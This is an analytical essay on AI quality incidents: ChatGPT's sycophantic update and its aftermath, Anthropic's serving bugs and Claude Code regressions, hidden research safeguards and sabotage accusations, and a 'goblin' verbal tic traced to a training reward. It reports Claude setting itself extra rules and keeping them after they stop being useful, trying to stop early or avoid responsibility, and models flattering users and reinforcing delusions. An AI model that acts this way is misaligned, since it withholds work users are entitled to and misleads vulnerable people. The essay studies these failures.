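In OpenAI's defence, it caught and reversed the fault quickly. Lambert says the episode lasted about three and a half days and thinks the company handled its response "very well". He attributes the flattery to a simple error in training and evaluation, and rejects the suspicion, which he says is common among respected people in the field, that OpenAI did it on purpose. Willison found OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

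The rollback was fast, and few industries can withdraw a faulty product from all their customers in a day. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days exposed a very large number of people to the update.

The rollback also didn't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI replaced HH, which had provoked an outcry in a weekend, with a version from late March, known internally as GG, that flattered users less but still did so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. They report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been getting puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

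The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. By October 2026, at least 13 lawsuits alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Digital Trends in *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. These cases are weak evidence about the April update, which was live for only a few days, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. But they do suggest that how quickly a company rolls back an update is a poor measure of how well it has dealt with flattery.

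### The promised changes

OpenAI promised to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process;
- treat problems of behaviour, including personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good;
- give hands-on testing more weight;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- consider an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
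- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between personalities.

OpenAI visibly kept some of these promises. In August 2025 it published sycophancy scores in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the safety testing of GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default. When it later made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", it announced the change, described it as subtle and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. A user quotes the announcement in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum complaining that "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers where it hadn't before. Customers can also now choose a personality, and Dataconomy quotes OpenAI as saying that the new ones all met its internal standard on sycophancy.

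It is less clear whether a warning can now stop a launch. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an updated model for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers, did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI launched the model, noting that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. As in 2025, it gave reassuring results from real use more weight than a warning from another kind of test. This time OpenAI disclosed the conflict, and its online measure counted bad responses instead of users' approval. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of all traffic, so a modest increase in bad responses to them is easy to miss. The document's safety section covers emotional reliance and mental health but gives no separate score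 for sycophancy.

The commercial pressure remains. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Later measurements of flattery

GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on OpenAI's scale, where lower is better, and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so the model may not have improved on kinds of flattery that the score misses. The A/B tests are better evidence because they sampled real conversations, but they too depend on OpenAI's judgement of what counts as sycophantic.

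Independent tests found similar problems. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another model play a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudo-scientific ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants graded every reply. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting flattery, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

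Kirgis and colleagues' other main finding is that models behave differently through the API than in the chat interface, which makes a developer's claims harder to check. Researchers usually test through the API, which lets software query a model directly, because it is cheaper than typing into the chat interface. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface, whereas GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. An API test would therefore have shown a roughly sixfold improvement or more from GPT-4o to GPT-5, instead of the threefold improvement in the chat interface. The API results also changed over time. When the researchers tested the same endpoint two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely.

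Longer conversations give a similar ranking. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) tested several models in conversations of up to 116 turns with a simulated user who became increasingly delusional. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o was among the riskiest and GPT-5.2 among the safest. Digital Trends reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

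Flattery in ChatGPT has therefore probably fallen a good deal since 2025. OpenAI compared against the most recent GPT-4o rather than the version it withdrew in April, so the fall from that version may be even larger.

Other developers' models are sycophantic too, and an average rate can hide higher rates on particular topics. Anthropic looked for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Willison quotes a passage in which Anthropic names two exceptions to the general pattern. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

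## Two declines in Claude's quality, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 and again in March 2026, people complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Each time, the company eventually found three separate faults, which affected different users on different dates, while many other users noticed nothing wrong. This made the faults harder to identify than the one in the OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, which reached everyone and was obvious within a weekend.

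Anthropic published a postmortem after each decline. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the servers and software that run the models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) covers Claude Code, an assistant that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Anthropic traced none of the six faults in the two postmortems to the trained weights.

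### Three serving faults at once

Anthropic runs Claude on processors from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and sells access through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It wants customers to get equally good answers from all of them, so engineers have to check every change on many combinations of hardware and model. In August 2025 three faults got past them:

| Fault | Dates on Anthropic's own service | Models | Symptom |
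|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From 5 August; fix began 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray foreign characters, broken code |
| Compiler fault | 26 August to 4 September, or 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Sometimes loses the likeliest next token |

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a longer context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. Anthropic doesn't explain why short requests got worse answers there. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected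 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Heavy users are likely to encounter even a rare fault. If 1% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 36 has a 30% chance of being affected at least once. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one programmer could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague had no trouble. The fault was much rarer on Amazon's and Google's platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

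The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU processors. A feature meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. This was the easiest of the three faults to recognise, and engineers reversed the change after eight days.

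### How a repair exposed the compiler fault

The remaining fault was in XLA, a compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for TPUs. It surfaced only after a long chain of events.

To avoid nonsense, Anthropic draws each token at random from only the most probable candidates, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 99%. The serving software therefore has to sort probabilities that are spread over many chips.

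Claude computes these probabilities as 16-bit numbers. The part of the TPU that processes them is built for 32-bit numbers, so the compiler can save time by converting some steps to 32 bits. The default settings allowed this, and steps that should have agreed ran at different levels of precision.

Suppose the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008. A step that uses 32-bit numbers can rank the first higher. In the 16-bit format both round to about 0.4004, so a step that uses the rounded values may pick the other token. In Anthropic's software, such mismatches between steps sometimes removed the most probable token from the draw.

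Anthropic first noticed the problem in December 2024, in requests with a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At zero, the software should always choose the most probable token, but it occasionally dropped that token. Engineers added a workaround for this case.

In August 2025 they traced the missing token to the mismatch in precision. On 26 August they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code to correct it. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

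The workaround had been hiding another fault. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly. Its errors were supposed to be limited to the least likely candidates, where they hardly matter, but for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), it returned completely wrong results. Once the workaround was removed, those results began to affect users' answers.

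Engineers then had trouble reproducing the fault. Its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. They eventually wrote a short program that isolated the error and sent it to the compiler's developers. They also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which they had found was no longer too slow to use.

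The evidence for this explanation is strongest for Haiku 3.5, where Anthropic confirmed the fault. For Opus 3, Anthropic relied on users' reports that fitted the same pattern. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic correctly explained the December symptom but wrongly assumed that the workaround had no other effect. This is a practical reason for Cook's caution about root causes, since an investigator who has found one real cause may remove a defence that is still needed against another. Engineers might have caught the hidden fault earlier by keeping the workaround for a while and recording every case in which it still changed the result.

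### Why the diagnosis took so long

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month. At first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Once the other two faults appeared, users on different platforms described different symptoms at different rates, and the reports didn't point to a single cause.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users described. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a corrupted token breaks a line of code, the model may fix the line before the test ends. The score then stays the same, even though a real user would have waited longer and perhaps lost confidence in the tool.

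Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protection is sensible, but it kept engineers from examining many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

They also had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately connected the two. A single owner might have done better here, because one person with a list of every change and a daily count of complaints could have noticed the coincidence without understanding compilers.

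Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public status notices, shows how the diagnosis developed. On 9 September the company announced that it had resolved two bugs and was still watching for complaints about Opus 4.1. The notice described the misrouting as resolved, but Anthropic didn't finish installing that fix on its own service until about 16 September, or on Amazon's until 18 September. It also didn't mention the corrupted output that had affected Opus 4.1 in late August, although engineers had reversed the change that caused it a week before the notice. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September and published an account of all three faults on 17 September.

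### How a small slice hides a large fault

At first the misrouted requests were too small a slice of the traffic to change the average much. Anthropic has not published the success rates of normal and misrouted requests, so the figures here are an illustration. Assume that normal requests succeed 80% of the time and misrouted ones 60%. When 0.8% of requests go astray, the overall rate is

0.992 × 80% + 0.008 × 60% = 79.84%.

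To detect a fall from 80% to 79.84%, engineers would have to grade responses from before and after the fault began and compare the two groups. Suppose they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of responses they need in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 reflects the chosen error rates. This gives:

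| Comparison | Success rates | Graded responses per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, before and after 0.8% goes astray | 80% and 79.84% | About 980,000 |
| All traffic, before and after 16% goes astray | 80% and 76.8% | About 2,600 |
| Normal server against wrong server | 80% and 60% | About 80 |

The numbers differ so much because the formula divides by the square of the difference being detected. Detecting a fault that affects a tenth of the traffic takes roughly a hundred times as many responses in the overall average as in the affected traffic alone.

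In practice, even a million responses per group might not be enough. The formula assumes that nothing else has changed, but users' requests vary from week to week. If people asked slightly harder questions in late August, that alone could easily lower the success rate by more than 0.16 points. A larger sample would measure the fall more precisely but wouldn't show what caused it.

Comparing the two types of server over the same period avoids much of this problem, but the engineers have to know which slice of traffic to examine. If they don't, they could compare each of a hundred slices with the rest of the traffic, using a much stricter threshold for each comparison to limit false alarms. Each comparison would then need about 190 responses per group, and all hundred would need fewer than 40,000. This is feasible, but it works only if server type is one of the hundred slices and the logs record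 which server answered each request.

### What changed in Claude Code in 2026

In September 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating complaints. In early March 2026 it began investigating user complaints of another decline, and again it had trouble separating them from normal variation. This time it could quickly rule out the API and the serving software, because the faults were in the product built around the model.

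The earliest change was deliberate. Claude writes out intermediate reasoning before it acts, and an effort setting influences how much it writes. More reasoning generally gives better results but takes longer and uses up a customer's allowance faster. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort in Claude Code to high, and some users complained that the model reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen.

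On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its tests, medium had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the program and made the setting more prominent after complaints, but most users stayed on medium. It restored the higher default on 7 April and called the original decision "the wrong tradeoff".

The software worked as designed in this case, but Anthropic had misjudged what its users wanted. Tests could measure the loss of intelligence and the time saved, but only users could say whether the time saved was worth the loss. A small average loss may also have hidden a much larger loss on the hardest tasks, which matter most to some professional programmers.

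### The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning

On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to make it quicker and cheaper to resume an old session. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each request, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic caches recently used text to make it cheaper to process again. After a session has been idle for more than an hour, the text is no longer cached, and the system has to reprocess all of it. Anthropic therefore decided to delete the older reasoning once when a user resumed such a session, then let new reasoning build up as usual.

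The program was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once after a long break, but a bug made it do so on every later turn too. Suppose a programmer completes 20 turns, takes a long lunch and returns for another 20, and Claude produces one block of reasoning per turn. By turn 30, the intended design would have kept about ten blocks, but the faulty version kept only the latest. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program discarded even the reasoning from the current task.

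Claude continued to work, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw it repeat itself, forget decisions and make odd tool choices. Anthropic believes the bug also caused some customers to reach their usage limits unexpectedly early, because the repeated deletions prevented the cache from working.

Anthropic's staff use Claude Code every day, but two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for them to reproduce. One changed how the server queued messages, but only for internal users. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version.

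The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as tests of individual components and of the whole system. But the bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so a test that ran a task from start to finish without such a break could never trigger it. The bug also depended on how Claude Code's management of the conversation, the API and the model's extended reasoning worked together. A reviewer who knew only one of these could easily have approved the change. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

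Afterwards, engineers gave the faulty code changes to Anthropic's automated review tool to see whether a model could have caught the bug. When given the code repositories needed to understand the changes in full, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic responded by letting the tool consult more repositories.

The test is encouraging, but it involved only one bug, which engineers already knew about. Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran each model or how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms. The result also couldn't have helped users at the time, because Anthropic didn't release Opus 4.7 until 16 April, six days after the fix.

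### A length limit and a 3% drop

Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. To shorten its answers, Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail.

Anthropic tested this instruction for several weeks and, after seeing no decline in its chosen evaluations, released it alongside the new model on 16 April. During the wider investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, a method called ablation. In one evaluation, the length limit had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

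A drop of this size is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 80% to 77%, engineers need about 2,900 graded tasks per version to detect it by the formula above, or fewer if they give both versions the same tasks. On the other hand, someone who runs enough evaluations will probably find one that falls by chance. Anthropic doesn't say how many it ran or give a margin of error. The similar result for two models makes chance a less likely explanation, and since removing one sentence from a prompt is a small change, Anthropic didn't need to be certain before acting.

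### An outside audit of the session files

Claude Code stores records of its sessions on the user's computer, so outsiders could examine them. In early April a GitHub user called stellaraccident posted a long analysis of these records. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies the user as Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she wrote that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences.

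Ben Vanik supplied and analysed the data, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). He posted a version of the text, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, under his username, benvanik (2026). It covers 6,852 session files from four software projects between 30 January and 1 April, with 234,760 tool uses and 17,871 reasoning blocks.

The most useful measure is the number of files Claude read per edit. A careful programmer usually reads the surrounding code before changing anything, so a low number suggests hasty work. The ratio fell from 6.6 (30 January to 12 February) to 2.0 (8 to 23 March). Between the same periods, the share of edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and Vanik's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls.

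The weekly figures are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Anthropic's changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6; model decides how long to reason |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort falls to medium |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
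| 23 March | 2.0 | Deletion bug |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

About two-thirds of the fall happened before Anthropic lowered the default effort, even excluding the first week, for which the records cover at most three days. None of the three faults in the April postmortem can explain that part of the fall.

Vanik himself attributed the decline to Claude reasoning less. The text of its reasoning disappeared from the session files in early March, so he estimated its length from a signature attached to each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks that still showed the text, the signature was closely correlated with the text's length (0.97). He estimated that the typical block had shrunk by 67% by late February. He suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to demand and had hidden the text so customers wouldn't notice.

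Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the text changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned. He offered two other explanations for the shorter reasoning. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had begun letting the model decide how long to reason, and in early March it had lowered the default effort. The audit's author answered that the problem persisted at maximum effort with the February feature switched off.

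Cherny's reply gives a plausible reason for the early decline. It also reveals a weakness in the audit, because most of the audit's "good" period came before Opus 4.6 launched. If Vanik switched to Opus 4.6 when it launched, he was partly comparing two models rather than one model before and after a hidden change.

The audit has other weaknesses. Most of the January records were lost, and judging from the percentages, the good period contained only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the later period. Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running between five and ten or more in March, when he expanded to ten projects. Some of the deterioration could come from the new projects, or from giving each session less attention.

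Another of its measures, the number of times a script caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, rose from zero to 173 in 17 days. But Vanik wrote the script in response to such behaviour and added each phrase it searches for after a particular incident, so the count would tend to be higher after the incidents than before them.

The evidence that Claude's reasoning was rationed by demand is weaker still. Before March, its estimated reasoning varied little between working hours and the rest of the day. Afterwards it was about 18% lower outside working hours, the opposite of what Vanik had expected. He took low values at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time as a sign of heavy evening traffic, but a few of any 24 hourly averages will usually be low by chance.

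Claude wrote the report from Vanik's data and ended it with a plea for the return of its "ability to think". Commenters on Hacker News found this ironic. Claude's authorship doesn't invalidate the counts, which other people with session files could repeat, but the model's remarks about its own condition aren't further evidence of a decline.

Even so, the audit was much more informative than the complaint that Claude felt worse. It found that measurable behaviour had changed in long sessions on complicated code, and it gave approximate dates, but it could not establish why. One commenter suggested a more direct test, sending the same prompts through a subscription and through the API and comparing the results. A consistent difference would have pointed to Claude Code or the subscription service rather than the model.

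Other outside figures are less informative. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites the head of the security company TrustedSec, who said his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code by tracking defects, security problems and how often Claude completed tasks. Nolan doesn't report how many tasks the team examined or how it combined these measures into one figure. She also reports tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These tests show hardly any decline.

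### Complaints about Anthropic's response

Many users were as angry about Anthropic's response as about the faults. Nolan reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit. Several users said they felt "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Rajesh Jethwa, a software executive quoted by LeadDev, called the postmortem constructive but noted that it came about seven weeks after the earliest change.

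Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open, saying it had announced its changes in the program and its public list of updates, and that the postmortem documented the technical causes in full. This is a fair defence of the lower effort setting. But Anthropic could not have announced the deletion bug, because it didn't know about it, and users who had correctly noticed it spent two weeks hearing about settings that wouldn't fix it.

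Some customers suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save it. All three changes were meant to make Claude Code faster or reduce its token use, and Anthropic told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. But users had complained about long waits, which is enough to explain the change to the effort setting. The deletion bug probably increased Anthropic's costs, because it stopped the cache from working. The public evidence therefore doesn't show that a shortage caused the decline, though pressure to save tokens may have made such changes more attractive.

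The company also said it never intentionally degrades its models. Whether the effort setting is an exception depends on what counts as degrading. The model was unchanged and users could restore the old setting, but Anthropic knowingly chose a default that scored slightly lower in its own tests of intelligence.

### The promises of 2025 and the failures of 2026

Anthropic's three promises from September 2025 hold up unevenly against what happened the following spring:

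| Promise in 2025 | Experience in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software | Evaluations initially missed the deletion bug and the cost of the length limit |
| Continuous quality evaluations on live systems | Anthropic quickly ruled out the API and serving software, but the faults were in Claude Code |
| Faster tools for investigating users' reports | Anthropic took over a week to find the deletion bug |

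The earlier reforms may well have helped. In 2025 Anthropic needed weeks to find out what was wrong with its servers, whereas in 2026 it could immediately confirm that they were working correctly. Anthropic doesn't say whether the new evaluations were the reason. But most of the work in 2025 concerned whether the servers ran the model correctly, and even a perfect check of the servers could not have detected a program that sent them incomplete conversations.

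In April 2026 Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also said it would test every change to the system prompt on each model with a broad set of evaluations, and more gradually introduce changes that might reduce Claude's intelligence.

These measures closely match the faults that prompted them. The tests of system prompts would probably have caught the length limit, since Anthropic found it with a broader set of evaluations. The promise about staff is less reassuring, because the deletion bug was hard to see even in the public version. A gradual release would have exposed that bug only if somebody compared sessions that had been idle for an hour with those that hadn't.

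The investigations in both years depended on several kinds of engineer at Anthropic and on users, who supplied much of the crucial evidence. Anthropic says it was ultimately able to identify and fix the 2026 problems because people sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

### Hidden limits and accusations of sabotage

In June 2026, less than two months after the second postmortem, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards designed to limit the model's help with research on language models. According to the model's published safety document, quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". They could, for example, alter the user's prompt or adjust the model's internal activity to make its help less effective.

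Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguards on 10 June, two days after introducing them, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). The company said that in future it would tell users when it blocked a request or passed one to another model. Edwin Arbus, a product and community manager at Anthropic, later admitted that concealing the limits had been a mistake.

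This was a deliberate policy, but it makes malfunctions harder to diagnose. Someone who received poor help from Fable 5 in those two days could not tell whether the cause was a hidden restriction, a bug or an unlucky answer. Although Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a long technical document, the policy is also hard to reconcile with the company's statement in April that it never intentionally degraded its models.

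In November 2026 users again accused Claude of quietly obstructing their work, mostly in long machine-learning projects. Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained it to do so, as *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) also reports. He attributed some complaints to "overcaution". During a long task, Claude may set itself extra rules and keep following them after they stop being useful. Infobae reports that Anthropic had found the problem in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its internal work. Until it has a permanent fix, Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop those it no longer needs.

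Breunig is sceptical of the sabotage claims and warns that a model's apology is not evidence of what it did. But he thinks the hidden safeguards explain much of the distrust among AI developers. A disclosed limit could also account for some disappointment. Anthropic says it held back the newer Fable 5.2 in certain areas of AI research during training, so that it performs there at about the level of Opus 5.5. Anyone investigating a complaint about Fable 5.2 would have to distinguish this intended limit from overcaution and ordinary errors, and a user's transcript alone may not be enough to do so.

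## How OpenAI traced a word habit to a training reward

From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in answers that had nothing to do with them. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". The habit did little harm, but it makes a good case study because anyone with the logs can count a word and get the same number. Measuring flattery would require someone to judge each answer. It is therefore easier to separate what OpenAI's investigators counted from what they inferred. OpenAI published its findings in *Where the goblins came from* on 29 April 2026.

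### The first count

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

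These figures don't show how common the words were. A rise of 175% multiplies a rate by 2.75, which could mean an increase from 4 to 11 mentions per million answers or from 4 to 11 per thousand. In a personal blog post, *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici also notes the lack of absolute rates and confidence intervals. A raw count also doesn't distinguish a tic from a sensible use of the word. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the text needs at that point. It recommends measuring both the share of answers that contain an expression and the share in which it is unwarranted, since an answer about folklore may have good reason to mention goblins.

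OpenAI decided that the increase did not look especially alarming. This was reasonable if the test was harm. But a harmless symptom can have the same kind of cause as a harmful one, and breaking down the mentions by product setting would probably have taken little work. OpenAI doesn't say whether the pattern that later revealed the cause was already visible in November.

### 78 times as many goblins

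The habit grew with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported seeing "goblin" in almost every conversation, including three times in four messages. One reply suggested that the model had learned to use such words as short metaphors for hidden problems, as engineers do when they blame gremlins in a machine. Another suggested that OpenAI was watermarking its output.

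OpenAI could look at which users were getting the goblins. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the system prompt for the one called "Nerdy" told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality produced a small share of the answers and most of the goblins:

| Setting | Share of responses | Share of "goblin" mentions | Mentions relative to the overall average |
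|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2.5% | 66.7% | 26.7 |
| All others | 97.5% | 33.3% | 0.34 |

The ratio between the two rates is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78,

so "goblin" was about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as elsewhere. It could still have been rare. If other settings produced one mention in 10,000 responses, Nerdy would have produced 78, or fewer than one in a hundred.

OpenAI argued that if the models had just picked up an internet trend, the word would have been spread more evenly. The concentration is a good argument against the trend theory, but it doesn't identify the cause. The Nerdy prompt asks for playfulness, which could have encouraged the word, and people who choose a nerdy mentor may talk more about fantasy games. But a third of the mentions came from other settings, where the prompt couldn't have been responsible. Because the word had become more common from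 one release to the next, OpenAI suspected that its training for personalities was amplifying the habit.

### Comparing answers to the same task

During reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to each training task. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. If the tasks had differed, answers with those words might have scored higher only because they came from easier tasks.

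The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score answers with creature words higher.

OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21 datasets, with 16 favouring the words. If the reward neither favoured nor penalised the words, and the datasets were independent, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. That would be weak evidence if the investigators had searched through 50 reward signals, since the chance of at least one such result would be close to half. With several times as many datasets and the same percentage, chance would be a very poor explanation. OpenAI also had a separate reason to suspect this signal, because mentions of goblins were concentrated in the personality it was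 meant to encourage.

The comparison doesn't show which feature of the answers affected the reward. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward signal may have given higher scores to playful answers in general. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the answers again, but it doesn't report doing so.

Either way, training would make the word more common, because it raises the probability of the whole answer. The difference matters more for fixing the habit, because if the reward favours playfulness in general, a developer who removes only the references to goblins may get a different catchphrase, as Bogdanovici expects. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics.

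A slight preference can have a large effect when training reinforces it repeatedly. Suppose one answer in 10,000 mentions a goblin and each round of training raises the odds of a mention by 5%. After 100 rounds, the odds are about 131 times as high, and roughly one answer in 77 mentions a goblin.

### How the habit left its setting

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out why goblins also appeared without the prompt, the investigators tracked mentions during training with and without it. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt tripled from 1% of answers to 3%, mentions without it might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%.

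The habit could spread beyond the Nerdy personality because personalities differ only in their system prompts and all use the same trained weights. Training that makes the word "goblin" more likely after one prompt can easily make it more likely after others. The model would have to learn separately to keep the word out of ordinary answers, and the Nerdy reward didn't train it to do that.

OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. That would explain the parallel rise, but so could some other reward or batch of data that favoured creatures in every setting. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare their answers. OpenAI describes no such experiment here or for the flattering GPT-4o update.

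OpenAI also suggests that a feedback loop may have strengthened the habit. Developers often take answers that a model produced during reinforcement learning and reuse them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. If the Nerdy reward has already made goblins more common in those answers, training on them makes goblins more common still. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin, but 3% of the highly rated ones do. A new model that learns to imitate the highly rated answers will start at around 3%, even if nobody rewards it for mentioning goblins.

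A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search confirms that the data contained the habit, but it doesn't show how many of the examples came from Nerdy training, or how much of the increase was due to imitation and how much to the reward itself.

### Why GPT-5.5 still talked about goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. A drop was to be expected whatever had caused the habit, because mentions would fall by about 66% if Nerdy's users moved to settings with the average rate for the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words.

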